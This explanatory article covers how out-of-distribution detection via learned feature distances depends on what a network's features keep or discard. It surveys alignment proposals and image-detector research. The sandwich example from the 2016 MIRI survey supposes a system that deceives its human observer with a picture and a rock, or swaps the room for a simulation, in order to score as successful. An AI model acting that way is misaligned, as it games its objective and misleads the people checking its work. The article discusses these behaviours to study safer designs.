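# How "closeness to training examples" depends on a network's learned features

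## What it means to stay close to the training examples

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. The network usually does well on new cases that resemble those examples, but on cases that don't, its output can be badly wrong without any indication of error. For example, an image classifier may confidently label a photograph of something it has no category for. Engineers call such inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) because they come from a different distribution than the training data.

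One proposal for making AI safer is to let a system act by itself only on cases close to its training examples, and have it stop or ask a person in all other cases. The idea appears in research on image classifiers and in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their operators intend. Every version needs a measure of closeness. For images, text or plans, engineers usually compare the internal numbers that the network computes for a new input with the ones it computes for the training examples. How much protection this gives depends on which differences between inputs affect those numbers.

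### Between too broad and too narrow

*Conservative concept boundary*, an entry by the alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online reference work Arbital, illustrates the problem with whole numbers. A teacher has a category of numbers in mind and, in answer to a learner's queries, says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. The simplest category that fits these answers is "all odd numbers", but it also includes −1 and 9^999, which have little in common with the positive examples besides being odd. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is still simple and accepts only nine numbers. "Prime numbers between 3 and 19" is slightly more complicated and accepts seven. The bare list "3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts only four, but it is useless as a rule because it can never admit a new case.

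A conservative concept is a simple learned category that covers the positive training examples and accepts as little else as possible. The odd numbers from 3 to 19 and the primes in the same range are both reasonable candidates. They differ only on 9 and 15, which the teacher's answers don't settle, and the definition has no rule for weighing simplicity against narrowness that would decide between them.

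In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 survey of open problems from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the same problem for a machine that makes things. They imagine a system that learns "screwdriver" from detailed 3D scans of 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, and then has to make a screwdriver. If it has learned the simplest boundary between the two groups, an extremely tiny screwdriver may well count as a screwdriver, and tiny ones are easy to make, so the system makes one. If it has instead learned the smallest possible concept, only the 10,000 scanned screwdrivers qualify, and the system can't make any because it can't reproduce them to the precision of the scans.

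The survey quotes an observation by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that gives a general reason to expect something like the tiny screwdriver. He observed that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a situation, a system that optimizes it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If the concept doesn't include size, the system can make the screwdriver extremely small.

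Yudkowsky's other example is a burrito that is safe to eat. An ordinary learner excludes only what its negative examples force it to exclude. If it is trained with a burrito containing botulinum toxin as a negative example, it may still accept one containing ricin. If the ricin case is added, it may still accept one containing radioactive iodine-131. A conservative learner would draw a narrow boundary around harmless burritos, in the hope of also excluding poisons that nobody listed. According to Arbital, the boundary applies to the physical burrito rather than to its camera image, and a strong optimizer might still find a dangerous instance inside it.

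Paul Christiano (2016), another alignment researcher, replied that he felt hopeless about a learner extending "burrito" to new data in the intended way. He argued that if developers had a process that could identify burritos given enough time, a learner rewarded by that process could learn the concept "definitely a burrito" and stick to it, with no special work on conservatism. Yudkowsky countered that generalizing narrowly from samples looked much simpler to him than defining an ideal test, and the two did not resolve their disagreement. Another reply on Arbital proposed making whatever is most likely to be a burrito, and noted that this depends on a good probability distribution over what "burrito" means, as does Yudkowsky's approach.

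### Close in which respect

Whether 9 or 23 is closer to the positive examples 3, 5, 13 and 19 depends on how we describe the numbers. By subtraction they tie, since 9 is 4 away from 5 and 23 is 4 away from 19. If we describe each number by how many divisors it has, 23 matches the examples exactly because it has two, like every prime, while 9 has three. If we describe each number only as odd or even, both match exactly, and so does 9^999. Subtraction also has a fault, since it puts 14, which the teacher rejected, right next to 13.

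Closeness depends on the choice of a representation, which turns each case into a list of numbers, and a metric, which gives the distance between two such lists.

Raw pixels represent a photograph poorly. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and shifting the image sideways by a few pixels can change most of them without changing what it shows. Engineers therefore use a trained network to compute the representation. The network processes an image x in layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The list at a chosen layer is the image's learned features, written φ(x). In ResNet-50, a standard image network, the next-to-last layer outputs 2,048 numbers. A feature distance is a distance between φ(x) and the features of the training examples.

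What such a distance would have to deliver for safety has a precise statement in the work of Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent either acts or asks a mentor at each step, and its payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. They assume what they call local generalization:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

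Here π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action y in x, and L is a constant. If L is 2, using the mentor's action from a situation 0.01 away lowers that probability by at most 0.02. The x in the formula may be any feature embedding of the situation. Under this assumption and certain limits on the mentor's policy and the inputs, Plaut and colleagues prove that their algorithm's shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks questions both go to zero over time. The theorem assumes only that some suitable embedding exists, which doesn't guarantee that the φ of a particular trained network is suitable.

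### Two feature distances and how to score them

The nearest-neighbor distance needs the fewest assumptions. To compute it, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, calculate φ for every training example and divide each feature vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1. They process a new input the same way and score it by its straight-line distance to the k-th closest training vector.

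Suppose φ had only two components, and three training examples had the normalized features (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). A new input with features (0.6, 0.8) is 0.28 from the second example, 0.63 from the third and 0.89 from the first. Its feature distance is 0.28 with k = 1 and 0.63 with k = 2. Real applications use larger values of k. Sun and colleagues chose k = 50 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and k = 1,000 for the much larger ImageNet.

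The Mahalanobis distance compares an input with whole classes and takes account of how much the features normally vary. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how features vary, singly and together, around their class averages. The squared distance is

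d²(x) = min over c of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

Suppose a single class is centered at (0, 0), with a variance of 4 in the first feature, 0.25 in the second, and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the center, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16. These differ because a deviation of 2 is routine in the first feature and very unusual in the second.

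The formula in effect fits a bell-shaped Gaussian cloud to each class, with the same shape for all classes. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test of this assumption on their networks' features, and the test rejected it.

Either distance becomes a rule once someone sets a threshold, and the inputs below the threshold make up the familiar region. A common choice is a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar data. For 1,000 familiar images not used in training, this is the 950th smallest distance. The rule then rejects about 5% of familiar inputs by design. The share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts is called the false positive rate at 95%, or FPR95.

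The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three familiar inputs have distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.4 and 0.9, there are six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input. The unfamiliar input has the larger distance in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

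A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss a fair number of unfamiliar images. Sun and colleagues' best detector on CIFAR-10 averaged an AUROC of 0.979 over five unfamiliar image sets, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepted about one unfamiliar image in nine.

These scores depend heavily on choices made before setting the threshold. Sun and colleagues applied their nearest-neighbor rule to two versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. When the network was trained with the ordinary classification loss, 54.7% of unfamiliar images landed in the familiar region, compared with 38.5% when the loss pulled images of the same class together in feature space. Dividing the feature vectors by their length had an even larger effect, reducing the rate of such errors by about 61 percentage points. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors, which can put them far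 from one another and make the distance comparison unreliable.

Changing the metric without changing the network can help on one kind of input and hurt on another. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with the ordinary loss, the Mahalanobis rule let through 9.2% of photographs of house numbers, compared with 28.0% for nearest neighbors. On photographs of places, the Mahalanobis rule did worse, letting through 83.5% compared with 47.8% for nearest neighbors.

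Measured closeness also depends on which layer's features are used. When Lee and colleagues measured Mahalanobis distance at the next-to-last layer of a CIFAR-10 network, they detected 54.5% of the house-number images while correctly accepting 95% of familiar ones. Combining distances from several layers raised detection to 91.5%, though they fitted the layer weights on validation samples. Much of the information that distinguished the house numbers was present in the network but hard to detect at the next-to-last layer, where one would normally measure distance.

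Good average accuracy is not enough for a rule meant to prevent irreversible failures. Plaut and colleagues point out that a learner's average error per step can shrink to zero while it keeps making arbitrarily severe mistakes. If each decision independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal error, a system has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of making 10,000 decisions without one.

### Early versions of the problem in alignment research

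Taylor and colleagues considered several ways to obtain a conservative concept. One is to train a classifier and then make the object it scores highest, but this produces edge cases. Another is to train one network to make objects and a second to distinguish them from real examples. This may be infeasible for complex tasks, because a system can often distinguish objects more finely than it can make them. For instance, it may not have the exact shades of paint used on the training screwdrivers.

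The survey also suggests finding the important features of the training examples, then generating new objects that resemble the examples in those features only. This uses a feature distance as a design rule. Suppose the features come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input into a short code and reconstructs the input from the code. The survey warns that there may be strange objects whose codes match those of ordinary screwdrivers, and the rule would accept them. It suggests that good anomaly detection might reduce the problem. It also mentions accepting only unambiguous positives, which connects to KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning, a framework that needs no feature distance.

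The survey works through a related difficulty in more detail, with a system whose task is to put a sandwich in a room. The system has a learned model of the world in which each state S is a very long list of numbers. A person puts a real sandwich in the room, and the designers record the state that the model assigns to that moment as the goal G. They then score any other state by its feature distance from the goal:

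U(S) = −‖φ(S) − φ(G)‖²

The result now depends on φ. In state A, the system has put a real sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and has tricked the human observer into pressing the button that signals success. The current sensor readings are the same in both states, so a φ that summarized only those readings would score the two states equally.

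Future sensor readings do differ between the two states, because if the system moves the camera, it will show a sheet of paper in state B but still show a sandwich in state A. Taylor and colleagues therefore consider choosing φ so that a simple function of φ(S) predicts the sensor readings after any action. Such a φ would plausibly separate A from B, so the real sandwich would get the higher score.

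Selecting φ to predict observations fails in state C, where the system has unplugged the camera and the scale and connected itself to a simulation it built, in which the room contains a sandwich. The simulation responds to every action just as the real room would, so moving the camera yields simulated images of the sandwich from a new angle. All future actions lead to the same observations from states A and C, so φ need not separate them. If φ(C) = φ(A), then U(C) = U(A), and the empty room scores as high as the room with a sandwich. According to the survey, building a simulated world is an odd way to avoid making a sandwich, but the risk is likely to grow when the real task is very hard.

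The suggested remedy uses the state just before the system entered C, called C_{t−1}. In that state, the system could perhaps still leave the simulation and observe that there was no sandwich. C_{t−1} predicts different observations from A, so φ(C_{t−1}) should be far from φ(A). The remedy also requires φ to be "slow", meaning that it can't move far in one step. If φ(C_{t−1}) is 10 units from φ(A) and φ can move at most 1 unit per step, then by the triangle inequality φ(C) is at least 9 units from φ(A), and the simulated sandwich scores badly.

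Taylor and colleagues present this as an idea that still needs formal and experimental work. The argument relies on the switch being abrupt. If the system could enter the simulation over ten or more steps, a limit of 1 unit per step would no longer keep φ(C) away from φ(A). Each repair adds a requirement on φ and leaves the scoring formula unchanged.

A designer can also make a classifier more conservative by adding a penalty to the training objective, alongside the usual penalties for wrong answers and complexity. The added penalty grows with the share of input space that the classifier assigns to known classes instead of labeling as unknown. For a decision tree over discrete variables, one can compute that share exactly by counting the inputs that reach each leaf. A 256 × 256 color image has 196,608 separate values, so there are too many possible images to count. The volume-penalty proposal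 is therefore to measure the region assigned to known classes in the short codes of a variational autoencoder, a type of autoencoder that arranges its codes in a continuous space.

To estimate the volume, a search would start outside the accepted region and move inward along many lines until it hit the boundary. In high dimensions, the interior holds very little of the volume. In 100 dimensions, for example, the part of a ball within 90% of its radius holds less than 0.003% of its volume.

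The method works only if the autoencoder encodes unknown inputs outside the regions where the known classes lie. If it gives a wolf the same code as some dogs, the penalty cannot exclude the wolf without also excluding those dogs.

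## Why a distance cannot register what the features leave out

The wolf that shares a code with some dogs illustrates a limit of every feature distance. The pre-image of a feature vector is the set of inputs that the network maps to it. A collision is a pair of inputs that have equal or nearly equal features but differ in a way that matters to the system's users.

Suppose a program represents each whole number only by how many divisors it has. It then represents all primes identically, including 13 and 2,147,483,647. This is harmless for someone who wants any prime, but someone who wants primes between 3 and 19 needs to tell those two numbers apart.

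Any score computed from the features has the form s(φ(x)) for some function s, and

if φ(x) = φ(x′), then s(φ(x)) = s(φ(x′)).

The proof holds for any function s, including a nearest-neighbor distance, a Mahalanobis distance or a second neural network. As long as φ stays fixed, engineers can't repair an exact collision by collecting more training examples, changing the metric or lowering the threshold. A threshold strict enough to reject one of the two inputs also rejects the other. If the features are only nearly equal, the nearest-neighbor distances of x and x′ can differ by at most ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, by the triangle inequality.

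Image networks must map many inputs to the same features because there are far more possible images than feature vectors. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels takes 1,204,224 bits to store at 8 bits per value. The 2,048 features of ResNet-50 take 65,536 bits at 32 bits each. The set of images that share a feature vector (its pre-image) therefore contains at least 2^1,138,688 images on average. Most of them would look like noise to a person, and the count doesn't show whether a given pre-image contains anything dangerous.

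### A poisoned burrito with familiar features

Yudkowsky's burrito can be reduced to three numbers, for shape, filling and toxin. Let φ keep the first two and drop the third. The training burritos are (1.0, 0.9, 0) and (0.9, 1.0, 0), and the system accepts anything whose nearest-neighbor distance is at most 0.1.

A poisoned burrito (1.0, 0.95, 1) has the features (1.0, 0.95). It lies 0.05 from the first training example, so the system wrongly accepts it. A harmless burrito with an unusual shape, (0.7, 0.9, 0), lies about 0.22 from its nearest training example, so the system wrongly rejects it. Lowering the threshold to 0.04 would exclude the poisoned burrito, but it would also exclude the harmless burrito (1.0, 0.95, 0), which has the same features.

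Now let φ keep the toxin coordinate but multiply it by 0.01. No information is lost, since anyone could recover the toxin level by multiplying by 100. The poisoned burrito's distance becomes

√(0.05² + 0.01²) ≈ 0.051

and the system still accepts it. To push this burrito past the threshold, the factor on the toxin would have to exceed about 0.087.

A better metric can fix bad weighting but can't recover lost information. Suppose measurement noise makes the scaled toxin readings of harmless burritos vary with a standard deviation of 0.0001. A reading of 0.01 is then 100 standard deviations from normal, and the Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the usual variation, would flag it. If φ drops the toxin altogether, the metric has no toxin reading to rescale.

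### When every training example comes from one domain

Training can cause the first fault if it rewards a network for discarding whatever doesn't help predict the label. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about an idealized version of this for classifiers whose training examples all come from one domain (one kind of data, such as X-rays or satellite photographs).

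The theorem uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(z) is the average number of bits needed to record z. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and it is zero when a and b are independent.

Yang and colleagues assume that each input x consists of two independent parts. The domain features x_d mark it as, say, an X-ray, and the class features x_y determine its label y. The network computes a representation z from x without randomness, and z keeps all the information that x contains about the label. Finally, they assume that training finds the representation with the lowest value of

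L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

where the first term penalizes information kept about the input, the second rewards information about the label, and β sets the balance.

The first term equals H(z), because x fully determines z. The second is the same for every representation that keeps all the label information. Among these, the representation with the smallest entropy therefore has the lowest loss. Suppose half of the X-rays show a disease, so the label carries 1 bit, and the images also have one of two equally common tints unrelated to the disease. A representation that records only the disease has a loss of 1 − β. One that also records the tint has a loss of 2 − β and predicts the label no better. By the same reasoning, any information about domain features adds to the loss without improving prediction, so the best representation has I(x_d; z) = 0. As an illustration, Yang and colleagues suggest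 that a classifier might label Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores the color.

Ordinary training doesn't minimize this loss exactly, and Yang and colleagues accept that real networks may compress less. They cover partial compression with Fano's inequality, which relates information to unavoidable error. If two domains are equally likely and a representation carries half a bit about the domain, any method that uses only that representation to identify the domain will be wrong at least 11% of the time.

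The theorem also doesn't establish that images from outside the training domain will land in the familiar region, which has to be tested by experiment. Mutual information is an average over a distribution, here the training data, which all comes from one domain. A representation could satisfy I(x_d; z) = 0 on X-rays and still map a photograph of a house number to features far from those of any X-ray.

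Yang and colleagues ran their experiments on 11 single-domain image collections, including colon tissue, satellite photographs, plant leaves and yoga poses. In each collection, they held out a third of the classes to supply unfamiliar images from the same domain, and repeated this with five random choices of classes. For unfamiliar images from other domains, they used handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, chest X-rays and several sets of everyday photographs.

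Researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on each image collection in the study. The simplest detector treats a low top class probability as a sign of an unfamiliar image. At the threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 38.9% of images from other domains, averaged over ten of the collections. Nearest-neighbor distance accepted 25.8% and Mahalanobis distance 16.2%. These rates are high for an easy task such as telling tissue slides from house numbers.

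The averages conceal large differences between scores. For the network trained on colon tissue, the class-probability detector accepted 96.1% of texture images, while the nearest-neighbor rule accepted 17.8% and the Mahalanobis rule 13.2%. All three scores came from the same network, so it must have kept a good deal of domain information that the class probabilities failed to show. The collapse in this network was partial. (The abstract gives an error rate of 53% for this kind of network on handwritten digits. In the detailed results, 53% is the class-probability detector's average over eight outside image sets, and its rate for the digits is 38.2%.)

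The clearest evidence that single-domain training harms detection comes from DINOv2, an image network trained without labels on a wide variety of images. With its original features, a nearest-neighbor rule accepted 0.9% of images from other domains. After further training on a single domain, the same kind of rule accepted 25.4%. We can't tell from this comparison whether training erased the domain information or only reduced its weight in the distance. Yang and colleagues note that they didn't measure mutual information directly, and that a representation could contain plenty of it and still detect poorly.

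Their remedy, domain filtering, uses two sets of features in turn. The first stage measures an image's distance to its 50th-nearest training image in the original DINOv2 features and rejects the image if that distance exceeds the 99th percentile for training images. The second stage runs an ordinary detector on the features of the network trained for the task. With a nearest-neighbor rule as the second stage, the share of images from other domains that were accepted fell from 25.8% to 2.5%. The filter also worked between two kinds of medical image. Adding it to ReAct, another detector, cut the share of chest X-rays accepted as colon tissue from 41.0% to 0.4%.

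The filter depends on a clean training set. In a collection of rock photographs, a few outliers, such as a marble countertop, pushed the threshold so high that the two-stage detector still accepted 52.5% of images from other domains. Lowering the cutoff from the 99th to the 98th percentile reduced this to 27.9%, but a lower cutoff also rejects more of the familiar images.

Domain filtering barely helped detect unfamiliar classes within the same domain. The two-stage detector accepted 64.3% of them, compared with 64.4% without the filter. The DINOv2 features alone did worse, accepting 79.7%. A poisoned burrito also comes from the same domain as the harmless ones, so a filter that separates food from X-rays will let it through.

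### Keeping all the information is not enough

In theory, some networks discard nothing. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove this kind of result in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. These models read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector at each one. With probability one over the random starting weights, any two different prompts produce different vectors at the last token.

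In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final vectors as a function of the model's adjustable numbers. The theorem assumes the model's components are smooth in a sense that makes this function either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing one setting of the numbers that gives the two prompts different vectors. Random starting values therefore avoid the zero set with probability one, and the researchers show that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can't squeeze a region with volume onto a set without any. In billions of comparisons on six language models, they found no pair of prompts with the same vector. They also built an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the vectors at all its positions.

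The theorem treats the model's numbers as exact, while a computer rounds them. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each has 2^65,536 possible values. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, possible prompts outnumber possible vectors once prompts are longer than about 3,900 tokens, so some prompts must share a vector.

The theorem's more important limit for a feature distance is that it sets no minimum separation between vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues count two vectors as the same if they are within 0.000001 of each other. If the threshold for familiarity is 0.1, a harmful prompt 0.001 from a training prompt has a distinct vector but still passes as familiar, like the burrito whose toxin was scaled by 0.01.

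Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how little it helps to know that a representation keeps everything. They study detectors based on probability density, which measures how tightly the data are packed around a point. Such a detector treats points of low density as unfamiliar. If an invertible function f changes the representation from x to z = f(x), the density changes according to

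p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

where J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of f at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume there. Density falls where f spreads points apart and rises where it pushes them together.

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, with 95% of the data spread evenly over the lower half and 5% spread evenly over the upper half. The densities are 1.9 and 0.1, so a detector that flags low-density points flags the upper half. Now stretch the lower half by a factor of 10 and shrink the upper half by the same factor. The map is continuous and loses no information, but the densities are now 0.19 and 1.0, so the detector flags the common points instead of the rare ones. A nearest-neighbor rule fails in the same way. With 1,000 data points, the typical gap between neighbors is about 0.0005 in the lower half and 0.01 in the upper half before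 the change, and about 0.005 and 0.001 after it.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that this freedom is nearly unlimited. For any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is an invertible map, changing only one coordinate, after which the density at every point equals that score. Requiring the features to follow a known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, doesn't solve the problem in two or more dimensions. They also prove that for any familiar point and any outlier, some invertible map exchanges the two points' densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The map flattens the data into a uniform distribution, rotates a small region so that the two points swap positions, and then reverses the flattening.

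One example uses the colors of individual pixels. Most pixels are shades of black, and a few are white. The white pixels are about a thousand times rarer, but they occupy a thousandth of the volume in color space, so both groups have the same density. A third group, in a particular dark gray, has a tenth of that density. A detector that uses the true density therefore flags the dark gray pixels, even though the white ones look like the anomalies to a person.

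*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (2022) gives an analytic example with the same outcome, in which a change of variables aligns the ordinary background data with the rare signal, so a search for low density fails to find the signal.

These proofs show that bad representations exist, but not that training tends to produce them. Still, knowing that φ is invertible, or that its outputs are Gaussian, isn't enough to conclude that distant points are the strange ones. According to Le Lan and Dinh, the problem can remain even if the representation contains only relevant information and each coordinate has a clear meaning. The Mahalanobis distance cancels any invertible linear rescaling of the features, which is why it could correct for the toxin's scaling, but it doesn't cancel uneven stretching in general. A bi-Lipschitz condition stops a network from shrinking or stretching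 input distances by more than fixed factors. This rules out exact collisions, but the burrito representation with a toxin factor of 0.01 still satisfies such a condition.

Le Lan and Dinh consider ratios of densities more promising. Dividing the density of the data by that of a chosen background distribution cancels the stretching factor. In the example with the two halves, if the background is uniform between 0 and 1, the ratios are 1.9 and 0.1 before the change. Afterwards the background densities are 0.1 and 10, so the ratios are still 1.9 and 0.1. The designer has to choose the background, which amounts to a guess about how anomalies are distributed.

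### Similarity depends on weights

Such a choice would be necessary even without neural networks or probability. If each burrito is described by three yes-or-no questions (whether it has a standard shape, whether it has a standard filling, and whether it contains toxin), there are eight possible burritos. One can define 256 different yes-or-no properties from the three answers, such as "has a standard shape or contains toxin, but not both". Any two different burritos agree on exactly 128 of them. If every property counts equally, a poisoned burrito is exactly as similar to the training examples as a harmless one with an odd shape.

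This is the ugly duckling theorem. By the same count, a duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other. Watanabe, who proved the theorem, later proved a more general result in *Epistemological Relativity* (1986) that also covers the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle. An emerald is grue if someone examines it before some future date and finds it green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. All the emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, so the observations alone don't settle whether emeralds first examined after that date will be green or grue.

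Goodman makes the counting argument in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). If there are n things in the world and every class of things counts as a property, any two things share the same number of properties, 2^(n−2). Counting only the important properties does not solve the problem, he argues, because importance changes with context and interest. At an airport, a spectator may compare bags by shape and color, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by destination. He also imagines three glasses containing water, colorless hydrochloric acid, and water with a drop of red dye. The first two look most alike, but to a thirsty person the first and third are more similar. A feature distance based on appearance would group the plain water with the acid.

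Goodman called similarity "as undependable as indispensable", but considered it clear enough when the context is fixed. People who build detectors don't give all properties equal weight, and a trained network determines how much each property counts. It learns this from its training task, such as recognizing tissue types or predicting the next word. The distance is useful for safety to the extent that the differences relevant to that task are the ones relevant to avoiding harm.

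### Why some invariance is necessary

Invariance, the property that some change to the input leaves the features unchanged, also allows a network to handle new cases, so one could object that all this counts against learning in general. If a representation preserved every difference between pixels, nearly every new photograph would be unfamiliar, and a system using that representation would have to stop or ask a person almost every time.

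A useful φ must ignore something, as the objection holds, but that leaves open what φ should ignore. Suppose the representation in the burrito example were (filling, toxin) instead of (shape, filling), with the threshold still at 0.1. The oddly shaped harmless burrito would have the features (0.9, 0), which exactly match those of a training example, so the system would accept it. The poisoned one would have the features (0.95, 1), about 1.0 from the nearest training example, so the system would reject it. Both representations drop one of the three coordinates, but the second leads to the correct decision in both cases because shape is irrelevant to whether a burrito is safe.

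Which variations a network should ignore also depends on the application. Yang and colleagues point out that ignoring rotation can help with ordinary photographs but do harm in medical images, where orientation may matter for the diagnosis. No general rule about how much a network should ignore would work for both.

Labels only partly determine which features a network learns. Cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, trains a network to predict the label but doesn't require it to use every feature that could do so. Jacobsen and colleagues identified this as a source of excessive invariance. The two training burritos are both free of toxin, so training on them doesn't favor (filling, toxin) over (shape, filling). That preference has to come from other data, such as a labeled example of a poisoned burrito, or from a designer who already knows that toxins matter.

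## How feature distances perform on ordinary unfamiliar images

Researchers have to find out by experiment whether a network's learned features separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. They usually measure how well a detector using a trained network can distinguish familiar images from photographs of things outside the familiar classes, without altering the photographs to fool the network. In the best cases, detectors reject about 99% of the unfamiliar photographs, but in the worst they rank them as more familiar than the familiar images.

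### From ResNet-50 to large pretrained networks

The two standard feature distances are the Mahalanobis rule from Lee and colleagues (2018) and the nearest-neighbor rule from Sun and colleagues (2022). Engineers can add either one to a trained network without retraining it. This is useful because few engineers can retrain the networks with the best features, which were often trained on huge image collections, some of them private.

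The Mahalanobis rule's results varied widely between networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two networks on NINCO, a set of photographs that people had checked one by one to make sure they contained no ImageNet objects. SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly, but at the threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images, it accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images as familiar. A version of ViT-B/16 classified 84.5% of ImageNet images correctly and accepted only 31.3% of the NINCO images.

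Müller and Hein traced much of the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. In SwinV2-B these lengths varied far more, both within and between classes, than the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis distance predicts. Images with short vectors had small distances whether they were familiar or not. Detection improved when they artificially lengthened the vectors of unfamiliar images and got worse when they shortened them. This also explains why the rule often misses plain black or single-color images, which barely activate the network and so have short feature vectors.

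The length of a feature vector can make its distance from a class misleading. Suppose a class is centered at (3, 0), with a variance of 1 in each feature and no correlation. A familiar image with an unusually long vector, (7, 0), has a squared distance of 16. An unfamiliar image at (0, 1) points in a very different direction, but its squared distance is only 10, so the rule ranks it as more familiar. If we divide every vector by its length, the familiar image lands on the class center and the unfamiliar one is 1.41 away.

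To fix this, Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before computing the class averages and the covariance, as Sun and colleagues had done for nearest neighbors. This change consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks. With it, a ConvNeXtV2-L network accepted 18.4% of the NINCO images.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) is a broader comparison of eight ImageNet networks and 21 detectors on 15 sets of unfamiliar images. One of the strongest networks was EVA02-L, which was pretrained on a large image collection and then trained on ImageNet. With the length-corrected Mahalanobis distance, it reached an AUROC of 0.967 on NINCO and wrongly accepted 16.9% of the images as familiar. The best detector for ResNet-50 accepted 59.4%. Averaged over the 14 older image sets, the error rate was 57.1% for ResNet-50 and 21.2% for EVA02-L.

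These averages are slightly optimistic because they use the best of the 21 detectors for each image set, and an engineer who doesn't know which unfamiliar images to expect can't choose that way. Still, a Mahalanobis distance often performed best, and on the plant photographs, where a detector that combines features with class scores did best, EVA02-L accepted only 1.2% of the images.

Some of the remaining errors come from flaws in the test sets. Several older sets contain ImageNet objects, so a detector that correctly accepts those images is marked wrong. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 full sets with smaller samples from which people had removed such images. EVA02-L's average error rate was 22.6% on the full sets and 12.2% on the cleaned samples. For one set of animal and plant species, the rate was 40.2% on the full set and 15.1% on the cleaned sample.

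### Unfamiliar objects in familiar photographs

Photographs from another collection may differ from the training images in style as well as content, and a detector can use the style to tell them apart. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test that avoids this problem by looking for labeling errors within ImageNet.

They started with 2,597 validation images that an earlier relabeling project had not assigned to any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Two trained annotators examined each image, using a language model's description, reverse image search and pictures of the most similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator helped settle disagreements. Of these images, 655 clearly showed something outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) that ImageNet had labeled "electric ray". Another 962 contained an ImageNet object, and the annotators left out the remaining 980 as too ambiguous.

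Every network accepted most of the 655 images. DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, had the lowest error rate when combined with a version of the Mahalanobis distance, accepting 64.4% of the images. EVA02-L accepted 65.0% and ResNet-50 accepted 80.2%. Nearest neighbors did worse, accepting 75.3% with EVA02-L and 84.0% with DINOv3-7B. Chance differences in which 655 images the set contains would shift these rates by less than four percentage points either way, so they can't explain the results.

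People had already mistaken these images for ImageNet objects, and more than half show a close relative of the labeled class, such as another breed or species. Accepting them may be harmless in an application that only needs to recognize fish. But if users need to tell similar species apart, good results on NINCO are little evidence that a detector will reject such images.

### Missing information and badly weighted information

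A poisoned burrito can pass as familiar because the features omit the toxin or give it too little weight. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured both failures in image networks in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Their argument resembles the one for domain feature collapse but concerns new classes. A network that distinguishes cars from trucks may label a dog as a truck if the dog shares the features it uses for trucks. Having unusual features is therefore not the same as coming from a different distribution.

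To estimate how much information the features lack, Li and colleagues used what they call an oracle, a linear classifier trained to separate familiar images from a particular unfamiliar set. They trained it on features from four ImageNet networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two vision transformers) and tested it on new images from the same two sources. Unlike a real detector, the oracle learns from examples of the unfamiliar set it will be tested on, but it still couldn't separate the two groups cleanly on the harder sets.

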